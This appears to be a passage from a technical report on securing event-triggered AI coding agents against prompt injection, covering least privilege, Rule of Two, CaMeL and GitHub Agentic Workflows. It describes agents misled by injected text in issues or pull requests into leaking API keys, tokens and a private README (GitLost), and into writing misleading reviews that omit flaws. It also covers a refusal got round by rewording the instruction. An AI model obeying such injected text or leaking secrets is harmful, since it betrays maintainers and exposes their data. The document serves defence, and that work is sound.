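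For example, the maintainers might ask for a summary of each new issue to be posted in the responsible team's chat channel. The planner writes the steps before anyone opens the issue: have the reader summarise the issue and name the component it concerns, find that component's team, and post the summary in the team's channel. An instruction in the issue to print a token never reaches the model that can use tools. The outsider can still distort the summary, or make the reader name the wrong component so that the summary goes to the wrong team.

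*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addresses this second problem with a system called CaMeL. The planner turns the trusted request into a short program, which a special interpreter runs. The interpreter records where each value came from and who is allowed to read it, and checks these records against security rules before every tool call. The records are a form of capability, the idea Hardy proposed for his compiler. A rule that data from a private repository must not go into a public comment could stop a leak like GitLost, however convincing the issue was.

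On AgentDojo, one of the simulated benchmarks discussed earlier, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, while an unprotected system completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. AgentDojo's tasks involve email, banking, travel and workplace chat, so these figures may not apply to an agent that reviews or writes code.

CaMeL partly suits event-triggered agents because the maintainers' template can serve as the trusted request. The template must not contain the issue's text, or the outsider would be helping to write the program. CaMeL suits these agents less well when a rule blocks an action. It can ask the user for permission, but an automated workflow would have to refuse or wait for a maintainer.

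Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six such arrangements in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, including the dual LLM pattern. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model call handles each document and returns a tightly limited answer, much like the labeller that handles one issue at a time.

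They also consider an agent that writes software using other people's code and documentation. In their safest version, a model without tools converts this material into a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, and the coding agent sees only the list. The agent loses the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on. Willison wondered whether a harmful instruction could still be disguised as a 30-character function name.

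A bug report is harder to reduce in this way. A reader model could extract the software version, the operating system and the name of an affected file, all of which ordinary code can check against lists. But the most useful part is often the reporter's account of what they did and what went wrong. A coding agent that needs this account has to read an outsider's sentences while it decides what to change.

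## What does least privilege prevent, and what does it leave open?

An agent that reads a stranger's bug report may follow instructions in it, so maintainers need to limit what the agent can do if that happens. Least privilege means giving each run only the permissions, tools, secrets and network access its task needs. This can stop an outsider from using the agent to steal credentials or change code, but the agent may still give wrong answers.

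### Three conditions for serious harm

The three conditions of the lethal trifecta are private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) shows that an agent can easily meet the last condition, because if it can load an image or give someone a link, it can put stolen data in the web address.

One of Willison's examples is GitHub's connector for AI agents, which could read public issues, access private repositories and open pull requests. An instruction in a stranger's issue could therefore lead an agent to copy private data into a public pull request.

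Willison distrusts products that claim to detect such instructions, and considers one that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. Removing one of the three conditions is more dependable, because it prevents the theft however the attacker words the text.

But an agent can do damage without access to private data. If it can push code to a public repository, an outsider might use it to add a backdoor, even though everything in the repository is already public. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case too. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a session:

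- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, for example from a person who approves its actions.

A public triage agent has to read strangers' issues, so it needs A (untrusted input), and its maintainers have to give up either B (access to sensitive systems or private data) or C (the ability to change state or communicate externally). Without C, the agent can only suggest labels for a maintainer to apply. Without B, it can apply labels itself but has nothing valuable to steal or damage. Most projects will prefer to give up B, since automatic labelling is the reason to have the agent.

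In practice, the agent can't give up B completely, because it needs a credential to reach its model, and the repository whose labels it changes might count as a sensitive system. Microsoft recommends the same rule for workflows, but counts access to secrets only if the agent's tools provide it. By that test, a model without tools follows the rule even if the program that calls it holds a key.

Meta counts the properties within one session, so a project could divide the work between two agents that each comply. But if the first agent passes its answer to the second, that answer may contain the stranger's instructions. Meta also admits that the rule is hard to apply to background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. Many event-triggered agents are such processes.

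### A triage workflow before and after

The table compares two versions of an invented triage workflow in which a model chooses labels for a new issue. The reduced version uses the fixed list of labels and the separate labelling job described earlier.

| | Before | After | What an outsider can no longer do through the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token | Can write to code, issues and pull requests | No write access in the agent's job | Change code or other people's issues |
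| Project files | Copied to the runner, with the token stored beside them | Not copied | Find the token on the disk |
| Tools | Shell, file reading and web access | None | Run commands or read files |
| Secrets | Model key and permanent publishing token | Model key for this workflow only | Publish a release |
| Network | Any address | Only GitHub and the model's provider | Send data to a private server |
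| Build cache | Read and write | No write access | Plant files for a release workflow |

Several of these limits overlap, which is useful if one fails. Many agents can't work within all of them. GitHub's example triage agent, for instance, has to read files because it researches each issue in the project's code.

### The repository token and its copy on disk

Maintainers set the repository token's permissions by category, such as code, issues or pull requests. Some categories don't offer write access. In 2026, for example, GitHub added a permission for alerts about vulnerable packages that maintainers can set only to "read" or "none".

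If the token doesn't have write access to the code, an outsider can't use it to push a change, even if the model follows every instruction in the issue. But this doesn't protect other credentials in the same job. In Aikido's test on Gemini CLI, permission to edit an issue was enough to publish the model's API key.

The agent may find the token even if the workflow never passes it on directly. In the workflows that Isbarov and colleagues attacked, `actions/checkout` wrote the token to the project's git configuration file so that later steps could use git without logging in again. It encoded the token in base64, which anyone can decode. The researchers found this weakness in live runs, after the sandbox and network limits had blocked three simpler attempts.

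Maintainers can set `persist-credentials: false` in the checkout step so that it doesn't leave a copy of the token where the agent can read it. A later step that pushes changes then needs the token passed to it separately, and that step can run in a job without the agent. The agent can still obtain the token if the workflow also passes it in an environment variable.

### Why reading files can expose a key

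Removing shell access would have blocked the attack on Cline's triage workflow at its first step, where Claude installed a package and npm ran the attacker's script. GitHub, which owns npm, says version 12 no longer runs installation scripts or installs dependencies from git or remote addresses by default, which makes this step harder. But an agent with a shell has other ways to download and run a program.

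A tool that only reads files can still expose credentials, even though it can't run a program or change anything. Microsoft explained why in a June 2026 analysis of claude-code-action.

When maintainers let people without write access start the action, it runs Claude's shell commands in an isolated sandbox and removes credentials from that environment. But the file-reading tool ran inside Claude Code's main process, which holds the key to the model. Linux makes information about running programs available as files, and this can include their environment variables, so Claude could get the key by reading a file, without using the shell.

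Microsoft tested this in its own workflow with the shell protections switched on. The injected text presented the task as a compliance review and asked for the key in a slightly altered form, and Claude complied. GitHub's secret scanner, which looks for known credential formats, did not recognise the altered key. An attacker could then have had Claude post the key in a comment or send it to a website, depending on the workflow's tools.

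Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code. The fix stops the file-reading tool from opening some of these system files. This protects the key only if Anthropic has blocked every file that could reveal it. Microsoft points out that the key would not have been there to read if the tool had run in the same sandbox as the shell.

Maintainers could hardly have found this flaw by reading their workflow files. Microsoft's researchers first gave an AI model control of a test runner, and it found nothing useful in an hour. They found the flaw after giving the model the action's source code and directing its search.

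A triage agent that needs to read code can use a tool restricted to the project's folder. The tool also has to check where symbolic links lead, because the RoguePilot attack used such a link to get Copilot to read a token outside the folder.

### Keeping secrets out of the agent's job

A secret that isn't in the agent's job can't leak through a badly isolated tool. Maintainers can move publishing tokens and cloud credentials to jobs that run no agent, but the agent still needs access to its model.

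Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with only the permissions it needs. Maintainers can then cancel a stolen key without interrupting their other workflows. Microsoft also suggests watching for requests from new network addresses, sudden increases in traffic and calls to services the workflow has never used.

A proxy, a program that forwards requests, can keep even the model key away from the agent. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes one that runs outside the agent's sandbox. The agent sends a request without a credential, and the proxy adds the credential before forwarding it. Cloudflare's example uses GitHub requests, but the same setup could work for a model key.

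An attacker who controls the agent couldn't take the key and use it elsewhere, but could still send requests through the proxy during the run, so the proxy also needs rules about which requests to forward. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid credential may give access to a system without defining what its holder is allowed to do there.

Some agents can use a temporary credential. GitHub now lets Copilot's command-line program run in a workflow with the repository token, so maintainers no longer have to create and store a personal access token, which may give access to several repositories.

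### The shared cache and publishing tokens

In Cline's case, a triage workflow with few permissions could supply files to a release workflow through GitHub's build cache. GitHub restricted this route in June 2026. A run now gets read-only access to the default branch's cache if someone other than a collaborator can trigger the event (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Anyone could start Cline's triage workflow by opening an issue, so the workflow appears to meet this condition, and the same attack should now fail when it tries to save the altered packages.

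The new rule depends on who can start the run, so like many trigger restrictions, it doesn't account for whose text the run reads. GitHub still gives cache write access to scheduled runs and to runs started by `repository_dispatch` or `workflow_dispatch`. A scheduled triage agent may read dozens of strangers' issues, and if it has a shell, one of those strangers might be able to alter cached files through the agent that a release workflow will later use.

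Maintainers can close this gap by limiting cache access for individual workflows or jobs with `cache-mode`, a setting GitHub had introduced by late September 2026. They can also stop using the cache in workflows that publish software, as Cline did.

Permanent publishing tokens made the attack on Cline more damaging, because someone could use an exposed token days after the maintainers removed the vulnerable workflow. Trusted publishing lets a project release a package without storing a permanent credential. GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials from build systems the most effective way to disrupt such attacks.

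Trusted publishing doesn't help if the attacker's code runs inside the authorised release workflow, as it could after an attack on the cache. Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, adds a safeguard by holding a new version until someone approves it with two-factor authentication. It is optional, and it relies on the approver noticing that something is wrong with the release.

### Limits on network access

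Restricting network access can prevent an agent from sending a secret to an attacker's server. GitHub's own runners had no such restriction in March 2026, when the company published its security plans for the year (GitHub, 2026).

Projects can add limits on a runner's outbound connections. According to GitHub (2024), an organisation can place GitHub's runners in a private network on Microsoft's Azure cloud and apply its own outbound rules. *Harden-Runner Block Mode Now Available for macOS and Windows GitHub-Hosted Runners* (Kurmi, 2026) describes a StepSecurity product that blocks unwanted connections from GitHub's runners.

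Depot, which supplies runners, applies its filter inside the runner, so it warns that any process with root access (full administrator rights) can change the rules. By default, codex-action removes the agent's administrator rights, which would also help protect this kind of filter.

Even a filter that the agent can't change has to allow the connections the workflow needs. A triage workflow needs GitHub, where an attacker can read public comments. Guan's attacks on Claude and Gemini sent the stolen credentials out through such comments. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that Copilot's agent had a firewall, an environment filter and a secret scanner, but Guan still got the credentials out through an ordinary git push, which the firewall allowed.

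Network limits are therefore most useful when combined with limits on what the agent can post. If the agent can't write to GitHub, an attacker has to send the data somewhere else, and the network filter can block that destination.

### GitHub's plans for a firewall and scoped secrets

GitHub plans to build an outbound firewall into its service and run it outside the runner's virtual machine, so that an attacker with root access to the runner can't change it. Organisations will be able to specify permitted domains, network addresses and types of web request. In March 2026, GitHub was aiming to release a public preview in six to nine months, or between late September and late December.

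By 28 July, a smaller group of users had access to a technical preview, which GitHub said recorded outbound traffic but did not yet block any. The record could help maintainers discover a theft and decide which addresses to allow, but an agent could still send a secret to any address.

GitHub also sells a similarly named package firewall. It checks npm packages for known malware and other problems before installation, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026). The package firewall might stop an agent from installing a malicious package, but it doesn't control where the agent sends data.

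The March plans also included scoped secrets, which would let maintainers tie a secret to a particular branch, environment or workflow. GitHub says secrets are currently hard to use safely because they belong to a whole repository or organisation. A modified or unexpected workflow would not receive a scoped secret.

Tying secrets to specific workflows could have prevented part of adnanthekhan's attack on Copilot, because the new workflow that Copilot wrote would not have had access to secrets tied to the project's existing workflows. It would protect an issue labeller less if the labeller's own workflow has permission to use the model key, because an injected instruction doesn't change which workflow is running.

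GitHub aimed to make scoped secrets generally available in late September, six months after the March announcement. They were not among the completed changes in GitHub's July update, nor in a late September list of its announcements about Actions. Projects that want this protection now can keep valuable secrets out of any repository where an agent reads strangers' text.

### Harms that need almost no privilege

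An outsider can still make the reduced triage workflow in the table apply a wrong label from the list. Meta accepts this kind of harm as a limit of its rule. The rule addresses the most serious consequences of prompt injection but doesn't prevent false information in an agent's response.

A review agent can mislead maintainers with even fewer permissions, as Claude did when it left an unsafe comparison out of its review. Such an omission would do the most damage in a project that automatically merges changes the agent approves, because an outsider could then get code into the project even if the agent has no permission to push.

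Requiring a person to merge each change prevents an agent from merging changes on its own, but that person may trust the agent too much. In the documentation fork that Microsoft examined, the agent put an attacker's code into a pull request. Maintainers should review an agent's pull request as carefully as one from a stranger.

An outsider can also run up the owner's bill by submitting oversized pull requests, because the agent can't work without calling its model.

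A spending limit caps the loss, but an attacker who uses up the budget stops the agent from helping anyone else until the maintainers raise the limit or the next billing period begins. Maintainers can reduce what each attempt costs them by shortening long submissions before they reach the model and limiting the length of its answer. The agent may then miss the error message that explains a bug if it appears near the end of a long log.

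## How well do the measures work in combination?

Three inexpensive measures together stopped seven of nine attacks when Isbarov and colleagues tested them with GitInject, their program for attacking real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. The two attacks that still succeeded, one producing a misleading review and the other an inflated bill, don't require a shell or a stolen credential.

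All nine attacks arrive in a pull request. Six use an agent configuration file, with two attacks for each of Claude, Codex and Gemini. One of each pair is meant to steal a credential, and the other to make the reviewer overlook a flaw. The other three attacks use the pull request's description to steal a token, mislead the reviewer or run up the owner's bill.

To find out how much each defence hinders the agents' ordinary work, the researchers also gave them five review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing documentation that no longer matched the code. They ran every attack and task five times with each defence. The table counts attacks and tasks, not individual runs.

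| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Review tasks completed | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | All nine attacks |
| `persist-credentials: false` | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Four misleading reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the inflated bill |
| Restricted tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Four misleading reviews, the inflated bill |
| Markdown files removed | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | All three attacks through the description |
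| Author filter | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | None of the nine |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | All nine attacks, but the agent can't merge |
| `persist-credentials: false`, restricted tools and Markdown files removed | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | The misleading review through the description, the inflated bill |
| The same three measures and an author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | None of the nine |

### Why some attacks survive

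The setting `persist-credentials: false`, which keeps a copy of the repository token off the runner, had no downside in this test. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses `actions/checkout`, including those without an AI agent. The setting can't protect the Gemini key, because the attack reads that key from Gemini CLI's memory.

Restricting the agent's tools blocked all the credential thefts, including that of the Gemini key, because each needed a shell command. The researchers caution that they blocked the commands they had tested and did not prove that there was no other way to reach a credential. An agent that can still write files might also create a malicious file that a later step runs.

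Tool restrictions don't prevent a misleading review, because the attack succeeds when the agent leaves something out. They also don't prevent an attacker from inflating the owner's bill, because the owner pays for the text the model reads and writes whether or not the model has tools.

Removing Markdown files blocked all six configuration-file attacks, including three misleading reviews that the other two simple measures could not stop. The pull request's description is part of the event payload, so removing files has no effect on it.

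With advisory-only permissions, the agent can comment on a pull request but can't merge it. All nine attacks succeeded under this measure, because none of them needed a merge. Each succeeded once the agent published a credential or a review that omitted the flaw. Preventing automatic merges is still valuable, because it gives a person a chance to find what the agent missed.

### Why the author filter scored zero

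The author filter runs the agent only for contributors on a trusted list. All nine attacks came from people outside that list, so the filter rejected them before the model read anything. Isbarov and colleagues point out that this result reflects their choice of attacks. If a maintainer had merged a malicious configuration file before the project added the filter, the agent would still load that file when it reviewed a trusted person's contribution.

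How much the filter disrupts the agent's work also depends on the project. The filter broke one of the five review tasks, but a project that receives most of its pull requests from strangers would lose the agent's help with most of those requests.

Five tasks give only a rough idea of how much any defence interferes with the agent's work. Restricting tools and removing Markdown files each broke one task, and combining them also broke only one, which suggests that both measures broke the same task. Isbarov and colleagues don't identify it, but checking the documentation is a likely candidate, since that task would suffer most from missing Markdown files.

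### How the model affects the result

The researchers tested the defences against nine attacks that had already worked, each on its original model. Token theft through the description, for example, was tested on GPT-4o mini, the only model on which it had worked. All nine attacks therefore succeeded at the start.

A newer model might have stopped the misleading description, one of the two attacks that got past the three inexpensive measures. Six of the nine models in the earlier tests resisted it. If a project combined the three measures with one of those six models, the inflated bill might be the only attack in this set that still worked.

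The attack that inflates the owner's bill worked on every recent model the researchers tried. They estimate that 100 oversized pull requests would cost the owner $32 to $111 in model charges.

Isbarov and colleagues describe a related attack but chose not to test it, because that would have required producing prohibited and possibly illegal material. An outsider could repeatedly submit content that breaks the model provider's rules until the provider suspended the project's key. The reviews would then stop, and maintainers might mistake the failed runs for a temporary fault. The researchers rate this attack as low severity because it is easy to notice and nobody outside the providers knows how many violations lead to a suspension. A separate key for each repository would limit the disruption.

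### One run of GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product that turns a maintainer's written task description into a workflow, combines many of the measures from the last three sections. GitHub (2026) announced its public preview on 11 June 2026. Suppose a project uses it to run an agent that reads each new issue and posts a reply. GitHub lists the protections in such a run, and GitHub Next's *Security Architecture*, an older description from the company's research group, gives their order:

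1. Before any event occurs, a compiler converts the description into a workflow file. It checks the file's structure and expressions, fixes each action to an exact version, and runs security scanners on the result.
2. When an issue starts the workflow, a first job checks the role and permissions of whoever caused the event.
3. The next job sanitises the issue's text before the agent receives it.
4. The agent starts in a sandboxed container with read-only permissions and a list of permitted tools. A firewall controls its network connections, and a proxy keeps the credential for the model out of its reach.
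5. The agent writes the reply it wants to post to a file, and another step removes any secrets it recognises there.
6. A threat-detection job uses AI to check the file for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code.
7. A separate job with write permission posts the reply, provided that the maintainers declared comments as a permitted output.

Integrity filtering adds a limit on what the agent can read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the filter admits or excludes an item based on its author's relationship to the project and how the item has been vetted. GitHub Next prefers this to filtering by content alone, because attackers can reword an instruction or split it across several fields. The filter doesn't have to recognise an attack, but it can exclude useful text from strangers and admit a hostile issue that someone has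 vetted carelessly.

Isbarov and colleagues did not test this product, but their results suggest where it would be strong. An outsider would struggle to steal the model key or push code, because the agent has neither the key nor write permission. A misleading review would be harder to stop, since it would reach the last job as an ordinary comment.

### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, the security company Noma published an attack that made an Agentic Workflow post the contents of a private file in public. The workflow Levi describes in *GitLost* ran when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

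Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent then fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a comment that anyone could read.

According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model refused the researchers' instruction when they gave it on its own. It complied after they added a word that made the instruction look like a continuation of the model's existing task. Levi tried several variations but doesn't report how many failed.

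Most of the protections in the run were of little use against this attack:

- Read-only permissions limited what the agent could change, but the attack needed it only to read.
- The maintainers' settings allowed comments, so the job that posted the reply was carrying out a permitted operation.
- The stolen text left through GitHub itself, so blocking connections to unknown servers would not have helped.
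- A check on who started the run would have found the automation that assigned the issue, and not the person who wrote it.
- A step that removes secrets looks for credentials, and a private README file can look like any other text.

The threat-detection job could have caught the leak. Levi doesn't mention this job, but GitHub says it runs automatically when a workflow declares its outputs, so it probably ran and failed to stop the comment. Levi doesn't mention integrity filtering either, but the agent read the outsider's issue, so the filter was either absent or set to allow it.

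The agent's broad read access made the attack serious. The repository token covers only one repository, so the agent must have had another credential for the private one. Without that credential, the same issue could have made the agent post an odd reply, but not one that contained the private file.

### Whose fault GitLost was

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights focuses more on the workflow's excessive permissions and calls the workflow misconfigured. The second description fits the evidence better, because Noma used its own repositories and chose the settings that allowed the leak. The demonstration doesn't show that a real organisation lost data, or how many organisations use similar settings.

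GitHub's product allowed a workflow to read strangers' issues, access private repositories and post in public in the same run. This combination breaks Meta's Rule of Two. A maintainer might choose it, for example, so that the agent can answer questions about a product whose code is spread across several repositories.

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing, but neither Expert Insights nor Swiss IT Magazine's *GitLost* reports a reply from GitHub. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not yet documented it.

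According to Swiss IT Magazine's summary, Noma advises limiting the agent's permissions, limiting what it can post in public, and keeping users' text separate from its instructions. Maintainers can enforce the first two with ordinary settings, but keeping the text separate is much harder.

### What has changed since July

GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on its free and paid plans on 28 October 2026. In *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, Rojas (2026) reports that agents can now run in small virtual machines, which isolate them more strongly than containers do. Rojas also reports that workflows spanning several repositories can use enclaves, which are designed to prevent data leaks between them.

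The enclaves address the kind of leak that GitLost demonstrated, but Rojas describes only their purpose and reports no test against that attack, so organisations shouldn't assume that the new version makes broad read access safe.

Maintainers can also require a person's approval before any job that writes to GitHub runs. In the GitLost workflow, a reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing text from a private file in a reply to a stranger. But the reviewer would have to read every reply, and people become less careful as they approve more requests.

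By default, each run can now spend at most $10 on AI. But an outsider may be able to start many runs, so a project also needs a limit on its total spending.

According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections don't cover write permissions that maintainers grant directly, or custom jobs that they add. A maintainer who gives the agent's job a token with write access, perhaps to fix an error quickly, removes the separation between the agent and the job that writes.

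### Checking that a protection is active

An agent can also keep running when one of its protections fails to start. GitLab describes this problem in its comparable product, Duo Agent Platform, which runs agents in a sandbox that limits their access to files and the network. The sandbox needs suitable software in the agent's image and certain permissions on the runner. If either is missing, the agent runs without the sandbox, and the job's log contains only a warning.

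GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes such a job fail instead. GitLab warns that it can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own image or setup script, because the check only looks for the sandbox program and a project could supply a different program with the same name. GitLab suggests testing the sandbox with a run that reports what it can reach.

Even a working sandbox allows some network connections. GitLab's sandbox always allows connections to the project's own GitLab server, which the agent needs for its work. If the agent can post there, it can leak private text by the same route as in GitLost. Maintainers should also test whether the agent can read a harmless file in a private repository and copy it into a public comment.

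### Public issue triage

Limits on output matter most for a triage agent, because an author filter would exclude the people whose issues the agent is supposed to sort. GitInject's defence results are of little help here, because the researchers left out their two attacks through issues and compared settings that apply only to pull requests.

GitHub's *Example* recommends declared outputs and integrity filtering for open-source projects where anyone can start a run. The filter has to admit the new issue so the agent can sort it, but it can exclude strangers' comments and older issues that the agent might read for background.

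An agent that only needs to choose labels is safest with the fixed list described earlier and a model that has no tools. An agent that also replies to issues should be able to read only the public repository where it works, so that its replies can't reveal private files. Maintainers can use ordinary code to remove malicious links from the replies.

### Review of outside pull requests

Agentic Workflows triggered by `pull_request` ignore pull requests from forks by default, according to a February 2026 copy of GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. The compiler adds a condition that compares the IDs of the source and target repositories, which stay the same even if a repository's name changes. Maintainers can allow forks from particular organisations or allow all forks. The default has much the same effect as an author filter, since most outsiders can contribute only from a fork.

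A project with few outside contributors can keep this restriction and have a maintainer look at each contribution before starting the agent. A project that wants automatic reviews for everyone should begin with the three low-overhead measures from the GitInject test, which Isbarov and colleagues recommend as a baseline. It can load configuration files from a trusted branch instead of removing every Markdown file, so the agent can still check a contributor's documentation.

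The remaining danger is that an agent's review leaves out a problem. Maintainers can use the problems it reports, but they shouldn't treat a review that reports none as evidence that the code is safe. A person should still review every outside change before merging it, with particular care for code that handles passwords, tokens or permissions.

### Private repositories

An agent that reads text from the public should not have access to private repositories. If it needs information from one, the maintainers can copy the relevant facts into a public document for it to read. This takes more work than granting access to the whole organisation, but a successful injection can then reveal only what the maintainers have already published.

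Some agents need to read several private repositories, for example to find every project that uses a faulty component. These agents should take tasks only from people with access to all of those repositories and post results where only those people can read them.

Keeping the workflow in a private repository removes the easiest route for strangers, since they can't open issues there. Hostile text can still arrive in a customer's error report, an outside package or a forwarded email. Employees may also have different access rights, so if an agent can read every repository in a company, an employee who can open issues in one might use the agent to read files from another team's project.
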